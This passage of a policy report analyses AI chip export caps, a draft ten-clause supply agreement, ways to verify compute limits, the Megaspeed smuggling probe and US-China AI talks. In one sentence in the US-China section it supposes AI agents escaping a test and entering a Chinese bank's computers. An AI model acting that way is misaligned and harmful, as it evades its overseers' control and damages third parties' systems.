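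TPP measures capacity, so a customer that rents 758 H100s for an hour counts the same as one that keeps them all year. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The TPP threshold slows a serious training run but does not rule it out. If the parties instead capped only chip-hours, at the same total of about 6.6 million a year, a customer could use the year's allowance in three and a half days on 80,000 chips. To prevent large training runs, the parties would have to cap both chips and hours.

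A limit on capability comes closest to what worries a supplier. For example, A might let B use any model that cannot carry out a cyberattack of an agreed difficulty without human help. But test results depend on the tools and time that testers give the model, and users may later find better tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that American exporters supply kits with which importing states can evaluate models themselves. With such a kit, B could dispute A's results.

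Limits on users work best when the users are few and known, such as the approved buyers in the UAE. Limits on uses are hard to do without if state A is worried about AI in state B's army but not in its banks. The most workable combination is probably a cap on quantity, measured in total processing performance (TPP), and a short list of forbidden uses.

### A fixed cap or a share of the frontier

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold efficiency gain each year. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed cap allows nine times as much effective computing after two years. A country that kept to 49,900 H100 chips could then do what would have taken about 449,000 at the start.

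Other countries' clusters will grow in the meantime. Suppose the largest AI cluster in the world has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, and B may own 50,000. If the largest cluster triples in size each year, two kinds of cap have very different results:

| | At signing | After two years, fixed cap | After two years, cap at 10 per cent of the largest cluster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B's chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
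| Share of the largest cluster | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Effective computing (signing = 1) | 1 | 9 | 81 |

After two years under the fixed cap, B can do nine times as much as when it signed, yet it has fallen much further behind. Whether the cap is too loose or too tight depends on what A fears. If A fears that B will develop a particular weapon, B's absolute ability matters, and A would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep that ability constant. If A fears losing a military lead, a cap set as a share of the frontier preserves the lead without a new negotiation. B would usually prefer a share because its companies compete with foreign ones.

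However, tying B's ceiling to the frontier requires someone to measure the frontier. Companies may keep the size of their largest clusters secret, A might understate its own to keep B's ceiling low, and a single record-breaking machine in a third country could suddenly triple that ceiling. An average of the ten largest known clusters would be steadier than the size of the largest one.

GATT has a proportional rule of this kind for farm products. A country that restricts imports to support limits on its own farmers may not push the ratio of imports to domestic output below what it would be without the restrictions. To estimate that ratio, the country has to consider an earlier representative period, for which figures already exist. An AI agreement could likewise use last year's clusters as its baseline.

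The ceiling and floor should follow the same index. If a floor of 40,000 chips tripled every year and a ceiling of 100,000 stayed fixed, the guaranteed minimum would exceed the permitted maximum within a year.

### A short agreement, clause by clause

These ten clauses show how A and B, the supplier and recipient in the opening example, might write their agreement. A full text would also need definitions and rules for inspections.

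> Clause 1 (trigger). A may supply less than the floor only if B has broken this agreement, or if the chips or models present a serious danger to human life or essential infrastructure. A decides what response is necessary. Arbitrators may decide whether the breach or danger existed.

A would rather judge everything itself, because its evidence may come from spies and arbitrators can be wrong. To stop A from presenting a trade dispute as a danger, B would prefer to require proof of a breach. The draft follows the 2019 panel's approach to the security exception, in which a government chooses its own response to an emergency, but the emergency must actually exist.

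> Clause 2 (ceiling). B may import AI chips from A totalling up to 1.6 billion TPP each calendar year, and may carry a quarter of any unused amount into the next year. B will not use the chips to develop or operate weapons.

The limit is about 100,000 H100s a year. A yearly limit is simple because A only has to count shipments, but after five years B could own half a million chips. A limit on the total would prevent that, though A would then have to find out which chips B had scrapped. Because B can carry unused allowance into the next year, it has less reason to order chips in December that it cannot install until spring.

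> Clause 3 (floor). A will license exports to B of at least 640 million TPP each year, at least half of it in chips that first went on sale within the past two years. If A has not decided an application within 60 days, the exporter may ship. A may not set a condition that B needs A's help to meet, unless A gives that help in time.

The floor equals about 40,000 H100s, and the rule on age stops A from meeting it with obsolete chips. A's government can promise licences, but private companies make the chips and may prefer other customers. A could guarantee delivery by buying chips and holding them for B, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to promise not to obstruct B if B makes up a shortfall elsewhere. For that promise to mean much, A would have to waive some of its own law, because American rules, according to Brookings, apply to some semiconductor equipment made abroad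 with American technology.

> Clause 4 (protected uses). No suspension applies to hospitals, emergency services, water and power supply, or the defence of computer systems. These users keep the chips and models they already have. B will keep a register of them, and A may challenge an entry.

The register lets A tell protected users from others before a crisis, which Anthropic could not do with foreign nationals in June 2026. Cyber defence is the hardest item for A to accept, because a model that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But a hospital's diagnostic system is useless if its network is down. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems. A could reasonably insist that B's defenders use a model hosted in A,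 where the provider can watch for attacks. B would also like a right to new models, since attackers will have them, but a supplier is unlikely to grant it during an emergency.

> Clause 5 (notice). A will give B 30 days' written notice of a suspension, with reasons. If delay would cause damage that A could not easily repair, A may act at once and must open talks within three days.

GATT Article XIX has a similar rule for emergency limits on imports. A country must normally give notice as early as it can, but in critical circumstances it may act first if it consults the others immediately afterwards. Notice gives B's banks and ministries time to move to another supplier. But a hostile user could also exploit the warning, so A needs the exception for critical circumstances.

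> Clause 6 (suspension). A suspension ends after 45 days unless the arbitrators extend it. A may not suspend supplies for more than 90 days in any two years without the arbitrators' consent. A will deliver any missing part of the floor within six months.

If a suspension continued until B won its case, A would gain from every delay. Under this clause, A has to ask for more time, and supplies continue for at least 88 per cent of any two-year period unless the arbitrators agree otherwise. Late delivery makes up for missing chips fairly well, but it doesn't help a tax office that lost a hosted model for six weeks, so an agreement on services would need to provide financial compensation.

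> Clause 7 (arbitration). Either party may take a dispute to three arbitrators, who will rule within 45 days. If A ignores a ruling, B may suspend commitments of equal value, and A will compensate B from a fund that A sets up on signing.

The right to suspend equal commitments also comes from GATT, but it helps a small country little. After Antigua won its gambling case, arbitrators let it withhold up to $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property, but the United States kept its ban. The fund is meant to give B a better remedy. A would dislike paying into it in advance, and would dislike showing its secrets to foreigners even more. Closed hearings before arbitrators with security clearance would partly address the concern about secrecy.

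> Clause 8 (review). The parties will review and publish the ceiling and floor every year. If they cannot agree on new figures, both will change in line with the average size of the ten largest known AI clusters, by no more than 50 per cent in a year.

The default matters because one side will usually prefer it to any compromise. If the old figures stayed in force, a supplier that wanted to widen its lead could refuse to negotiate. With no limit on the yearly change, A might be bound to a tripling it never foresaw. GATT already requires governments to publish their agreements with each other that affect trade policy, though they may withhold confidential details whose release would harm the public interest.

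> Clause 9 (installed systems). A suspension does not cover chips in B or on their way there. A will continue repairs and security updates, except at a site where B has broken this agreement.

When a country announces an import quota under GATT, it must admit goods already on their way, although it may count them against the quota. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let B's existing services continue during a suspension and stop only their growth. A would lose a powerful means of pressure, because it could no longer disable B's data centres by withholding updates. Hosted models are harder to protect because B has nothing installed. B could ask A's company to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral party, but the company might agree only for an older model, because a thief would need to steal the copy only once.

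> Clause 10 (exit). Either party may leave on twelve months' notice. Clauses 4 and 9 continue for two years after that.

A would be more willing to sign if the notice period were shorter, but a 30-day period would let it escape every other clause by withdrawing. The additional two years give hospitals and power companies time to replace systems that depend on A.

### Would a supplier sign it?

Most published proposals for assured access combine guarantees with spare capacity, so that importing states do not rely on treaty promises alone. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests that middle powers negotiate framework agreements with the major AI developers, covering the government's own use and setting guarantees for contracts between private companies. Leicht distinguishes three dangers. A supplier may raise prices, which an importer can resist if it can switch developers. A supplier may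 also divert scarce computing to other customers, and since nobody can stockpile a model's answers, the importer should buy from data centres in several countries. Finally, a supplier may cut the importer off, for which Leicht recommends secure national data centres for defence work and a weaker but dependable developer in an allied country, while conceding that no importer can remove the risk entirely. Brookings also proposes shared stocks of chips, software that can move between providers, and reciprocal commitments.

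American proposals start from the exporter's interests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, recommends financing and diplomatic support for exports to treaty allies and important developing countries. IFP prefers cloud services that American companies operate, because the provider can check its customers and withdraw access. To reassure importers, IFP suggests data centres in their own countries and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing. These measures would protect the importer's data but would not guarantee its access, since the provider could still switch the service off. B would therefore need clauses 4 to 7 to restrain the provider's control, which is what makes cloud services attractive to A.

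A standard text could also save officials a great deal of work, because the parties would have to negotiate only the numbers and the list of protected users. IFP reports that the US government spent a year of intensive high-level effort on the Emirati deals before President Trump's visit in May 2025, and doubts that the government could do the same for dozens of countries.

Many officials would object that no supplier will bind itself in an emergency. If A believes one of its models is helping an enemy build a weapon, it will cut off access whatever it has signed, and most of its citizens would want it to. Chatham House warned on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic's models, that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

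Clause 5 of the draft still lets A cut off access immediately. A gives up only the freedom to extend the cutoff to hospitals, to continue it for months without an independent ruling, and to withhold its reasons. Governments have sometimes promised supplies even in a crisis. In 1975 the United States promised to make oil available to Israel if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere, even if an embargo had left the United States short too, and later administrations renewed the promise. But the United States was promising to share a shortage with a close ally, and had no reason to fear how Israel would use the oil. An AI supplier would find it much easier to guarantee access during a chip shortage than during a security scare.

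Leicht expects exporters to hesitate before cutting anyone off, because it would ruin their credibility for a long time. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the June order damaged American hopes of exporting AI. So far the damage looks smaller than either suggests, since foreign governments complained but mostly kept seeking American models. If a supplier can expect its customers to come back, concern for its reputation will not protect them, so a fund that A has already paid into would give B more security.

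## How could each side check that an AI limit is kept?

State A can count the chips it sells to state B, and inspectors can confirm that most of them are where B says they are. Finding out who is using the chips is harder. Nobody yet has a proven way to check what thousands of chips are computing without exposing their owner's secrets, so a limit on AI deployment would still depend heavily on inspectors, informers and spies.

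### Number, place, user and purpose

In the draft agreement, B promises to import no more than 1.6 billion TPP of chips a year and not to use them for weapons. To check those promises, A has to find out how many chips B has, where they are, who uses them and what for.

Counting B's chips is the easiest check because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A also has its own export records, though they leave out any chips that B smuggled in or made itself. Location is harder to check than number because chips can be moved after an inspection. To identify the users, A needs information from outside the data centre, since customers rent chips over the internet and may resell what they rent. Purpose is the hardest to check because the same chips can serve a hospital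 or an army, and the data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, covers AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. In its scheme, a state declares its data centres and what it does with them. The other side then has to confirm that the declared work took place, that the rules allowed it, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the state has no hidden data centres.

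A side that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 10 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will hide a data centre, and the overall detection rate will be about 10 per cent.

### Registers and random inspections

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners update it when they sell or move a chip. Inspectors visit some of the sites and compare the serial numbers with the register. They can also leave cameras, fit the servers with seals that show whether anyone has opened them, and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a register and inspections could be ready within a year, because they need B's permission but no new technology. Malaysia's trade minister announced a step in this direction in November 2026, saying that data centres would have to disclose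 their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Inspectors do not need to visit every site. Suppose B has 100 sites, 5 of them are in breach, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

If five of 100 sites are in breach and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. The chance of missing all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32 per cent. A second round with a new random sample would raise the chance of visiting a site in breach to about 90 per cent if the breaches continued. To reach 95 per cent in a single round, inspectors would have to visit 45 sites. If only one site were in breach, 20 visits would find it 20 per cent of the time.

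This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every breach at the sites they visit. If they notice only half, the figure drops from 68 to about 41 per cent. Even half may be optimistic for a ban on military use, because such use leaves no physical trace on the machines.

It also assumes that B has declared every site. If B declares 97 sites and hides three of the five in breach, 20 inspections have only a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other two. If B hides all five, even inspecting all 95 declared sites would find none of them.

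Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, and satellite images rarely show which ones do. Companies are also learning to train a model across several sites, so a violator may not need one large building. If a state tracks every chip from the factory until its owner destroys it, its records will show when one is missing, even if nobody knows where it went. Tracking is weakest for the millions of chips that companies sold before any register existed.

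### Megaspeed and the servers in boxes

Even an accurate count of the chips in a data centre is weak evidence of where they will be a week later. In September 2024 an American export-control official visited a Malaysian data centre belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Some of the equipment was still in its original boxes, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which relays a New York Times report. American officials worried that the company might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

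The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed that year and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, its agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times claim that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia argues it had the Commerce Department's permission.

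Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. Both the American investigation and a separate one by Singapore's police were still open in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the chips. Nvidia's count is useful evidence, but it is not independent, because the company earned money from selling the chips.

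Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. That figure is for everything C4ADS linked the company to buying, though it is easy to misread as the amount smuggled. C4ADS traced only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips along the regional trade routes it examined.

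In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people over servers bought by an intermediary company in Southeast Asia. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks. The prosecutors also say the group used replica servers to deceive inspectors. If they are right, inspectors cannot rely on counting servers and need to verify each chip's identity electronically. The Trump administration says it has charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

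### Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can help show its location by answering a signed message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

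A location check works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another computer answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key but that outsiders do not know how well the chip protects it. They estimate that secure location checks are at least two years away, assuming a rich state would spend heavily to defeat them.

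A simpler version, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use and became generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends information about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can show where chips are but cannot switch them off. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that only the two newest generations of chips can prove their identity cryptographically. The H100 and H200 belong to an older generation.

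On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also plans to inspect equipment after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. By comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Smugglers will not install the software, but if all approved buyers have to run it, a chip that stops reporting will give inspectors a reason to visit.

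Congress may soon make some form of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, company statements and data-centre visits, and did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. In early December congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

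The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Now that Nvidia requires its own tracking software, the industry can hardly argue that tracking cooperative customers is infeasible. Its doubts are more reasonable if a government owns the chips and is trying to defeat the check.

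The wording on inspections may also be too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text allowed "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, so audits need to be random or at very short notice. The act also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

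### Who is renting the chips?

Chinese companies were using some of Megaspeed's chips, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed's largest customer was Alibaba, which used the chips remotely. American rules generally allowed such remote use until November 2026, and no location check would have revealed it.

Data centres have to identify their customers by asking for company documents and finding out who owns each company and who pays the bills. This works reasonably well when one large customer rents directly from the operator, but badly when a customer resells computing power, because each seller may know only the next buyer. A large customer can also spread its orders among unrelated data centres. The operators would notice this only if they reported big customers to a shared register, which they would probably resist because their customer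 lists are valuable.

A could require checks only above a certain size, as the November rule does, which would spare small businesses a lot of paperwork. But an army could run a finished model on fewer chips than the rule's threshold of about 758 H100s.

### Power, network traffic and recomputation

Electricity meters give a rough measure of how hard the chips are working. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 5,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load. If B's declared work should need 5 megawatts and the meter shows 6.4, the extra power could be running 1,000 chips on something else. Sensors on each server would give a more precise figure. Baker and colleagues warn that someone would first have to work out how much power an efficient version of each job should use, because B could hide undeclared work by claiming that its declared jobs are inefficient.

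A can check that B did the declared work by repeating part of it. Suppose B logs a training run in 1,000 segments and saves the state of the model after each one. A picks 30 segments at random and runs them again. If B invented 100 of the 1,000, A would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, while repeating only 3 per cent of the original computing. But B might be able to fake records that survive this test, and researchers are still looking for ways to detect such fakes. A also can't detect work that B never logged this way, so it would need the power readings as well.

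Devices on the cables between chips could record a sample of the data passing through and compare it with the log. Tapping every connection would require new hardware, because manufacturers often package the networking parts with the chips. The devices also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless B shared the key.

Checks inside the chips could give the most detail. An existing feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could log everything the chip does. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would stop a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security rating. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

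Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor next to each AI chip, housed in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that the devices would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

Another proposed check requires no access to the owner's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Training a large model requires many groups to exchange a lot of data, which the slow connections would prevent. Answering text questions requires very little data exchange, so it could continue. The method is therefore promising for limiting training, but it cannot enforce a limit on deployment because it is designed to allow deployment.

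| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and inspections | How many declared chips there are, and where | Possible within a year if the host agrees |
| Location checks | Where reporting chips are | In use, but not proven against a hostile state |
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | In use, but weak when customers resell |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much work the chips do | Meters exist; the analysis needs development |
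| Network taps | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Need development, and in some cases new hardware |
| Recomputation | Whether logged work took place | Needs secure shared machines and better tests for fakes |
| Security features in chips | What software and data a chip used | Partly available, but probably breakable |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any of these | Available, but with unknown reliability |

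### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees may know what no sensor can measure, such as the purpose of a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a team of 20. The chances are not independent, however, since a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Fewer people will also know about a project as AI systems do more of the engineering.

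Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff some of what their employer has declared, so that staff can recognise false statements. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which make it harder for a government to silence someone without attracting attention. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

The US Senate passed a narrower scheme in May 2026. It would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The money may persuade shipping clerks and salespeople to report, but it is less likely to persuade an officer in B's army, who could face a treason charge.

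Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission, so they can keep monitoring when inspections stop, as they did after Russia shut out American inspectors under New START. But a state that relies on an intercepted message or a spy may be unable to show its evidence to an arbitrator, or even to its partner. Intelligence may be most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

### Why deployment is harder to check than training

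Unlike a large training run, each copy of a finished model can run on a single server. If A's estimate of B's power use is wrong by 5 per cent at a data centre of 5,000 H100s, the error equals the power used by 250 chips, enough to run about 30 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. Baker and colleagues think that A could miss small deployments because of such errors, and that only checks inside the chips or on the network might reveal them.

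Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely guarded data centre, so that every copy stays under observation. This could work for a model that A's company hosts, but not for an open-weight model, which B's army can run on its own machines.

Resale is also a bigger problem with services than with chips. A hospital software company may build its product on a model from A's company and sell it to a ministry, whose staff use it for police work. A's company sees the software company's requests but may not know who typed them. It could read the requests to look for forbidden uses, but that would also expose patients' records.

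Civilian and military users can also share one data centre, or even one chip at different hours. The parties could make military use easier to check by requiring B to put its military work in separate halls with their own electricity meters. A would not know what happened inside those halls, but it could limit their size. Inspectors and whistleblowers could then look for military users in the civilian halls, which is still difficult but easier than judging the purpose of every request.

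### Secrets, sovereignty and one-sided inspection

An inspector who could see everything in a data centre could steal the models in it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose running the inspecting state's tests inside a protected part of a chip, or on a small shared cluster, and releasing only a result such as "pass" or "fail". On the shared cluster, A would supply and guard the machines, while B would guard the room and control everything that left it. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions. The results could still reveal a single important fact, such as whether B's navy uses a certain model, so the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance.

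The UK AI Security Institute tried part of this approach when it ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The participants were cooperating, so the trial did not show that the technology would resist a hostile government.

B may fear that A could hide a microphone or an off switch in the monitoring devices. To guard against this, both states could use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample. B could also keep the devices off the internet. Inspectors need watching too, and host countries already provide escorts for nuclear inspectors.

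B may also object to sending data about its hospitals or ministries abroad. A shared cluster on B's territory would keep that data in the country. B may find Nvidia's software harder to accept because it sends its readings to an American company's service. Those readings cover the hardware rather than users' files, but they show how busy the chips are, which could be sensitive at a defence site. B's regulator could instead collect the readings and give A only the number of chips at each site, with occasional visits to check the figures. If the agreement only bans moving chips to another country, a location check could report only the country.

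Usually only the supplier carries out inspections. G42 is piloting a system that would let American partners monitor its chips, but no published term gives the UAE a similar view of American data centres. This is partly reasonable, since only the recipient has promised to restrict how it uses the chips. The recipient can check the supplier's main promise by counting deliveries, but it cannot tell whether the supplier is using inspections to collect commercial secrets, or whether the supplier is being honest when it claims a breach.

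B's officials could take part in every visit, as Singapore's did at Megaspeed, and both governments could receive the same report. An international body could choose the sites, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants for states that do not trust each other. If the chips had a remote lock, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use, so that A alone could not shut the chips down over a disputed inspection. If a finding is unclear, A could ask for an explanation, then for a closer look at the site, before demanding a temporary halt there.

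## Could the United States and China accept reciprocal AI limits?

The United States says that it and China accepted a reciprocal limit in November 2026, when President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Neither government has published the terms, and neither has to show the other that it is complying. A shared limit on computing power would be much harder to agree on, because it would constrain the leading country more, and Trump believes that the United States is well ahead.

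### What the two governments have put in writing

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments gave slightly more detail when Xi visited Washington that September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House used almost the same words, but it called the technology "super intelligence" and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, while the Chinese ministry used "AI".

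The dialogue is for exchanging views and the channel is for messages after something has gone wrong, so neither text limits anything. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side must tell the other. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank's computers, Washington might have to tell Beijing at once, or only if the company could not stop them, or not at all.

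Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who pushed for the channel, has suggested more substantial topics for later talks, including protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has not set out a clear public agenda, as a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing acknowledges, so most of the proposed topics are American.

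The next exchange was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The Korea Times understood the date to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month, so officials may count that meeting as the exchange. The two militaries had also promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their officers met in Washington and Shanghai in November, but progress on the memorandum was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

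### Human involvement in major military actions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

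China's published account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) relay Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but they do not mention military decisions. They use the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's, so the two governments have not settled what to call the subject. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the countries' relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could eventually put the military understanding in writing.

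The understanding limits a use of AI but leaves each side free to develop any capability. The Pentagon and China's army can still train autonomous drones and buy as many chips as they want. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, can still create the Autonomous Warfare Command that he announced plans for in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Leaving capabilities unrestricted made the agreement easy to accept, but it also makes compliance hard to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval may differ from one that doesn't only by a software setting.

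Bessent described the limit in three ways during the same interview, and each has a different scope. If humans must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, the limit covers even a program that orders fuel for trucks. If AI may not be autonomous in "major military actions", the limit covers much less. He also said that no major operation "should be launched" without a human, which might apply only to the start. A general could then approve a campaign and let AI choose every target afterward.

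Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. What counts as "major" might depend on the number of weapons, the number of likely deaths or the target. A strike on a nuclear command post could need only one missile and still be the most dangerous act of a war. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow, and the leaders have not explained whether defending a ship this way counts. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence for each target or one who has ten seconds to press "cancel".

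Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will simply follow the AI's recommendations unless the limits specify which decisions people must make. An officer who approved every recommendation would still satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

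Xi and President Joe Biden set a better-drafted precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The affirmation was much narrower than the 2026 understanding, but the meaning of a nuclear launch is clear, and no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine anyway. The two governments could extend it to other decisions one at a time, such as whether to attack each other's early-warning satellites.

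### H200 sales as a limit without a treaty

The United States and China also limit Chinese access to American chips through separate policies that neither has promised to keep. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security began considering applications case by case the following month.

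Besides setting conditions on testing, security and American supply, the BIS rule caps exports of each chip model to China at half the total computing power of that model sold to American customers. If Americans bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese companies could buy up to 200,000. The rule guarantees no minimum, since BIS can refuse any application. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

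China appears to have kept purchases down for its own reasons. In 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he linked to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times. He thought those chips were probably many years behind, though as a US official he has an interest in that view. Neither government has published the number of H200s sold.

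Chinese companies that could rent better chips in Malaysia had less need of a licensed H200, so low orders do not show that they had little use for American chips. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The November remote-access rule makes renting harder, so H200 orders in 2027 will be a better test of whether China wants to do without them.

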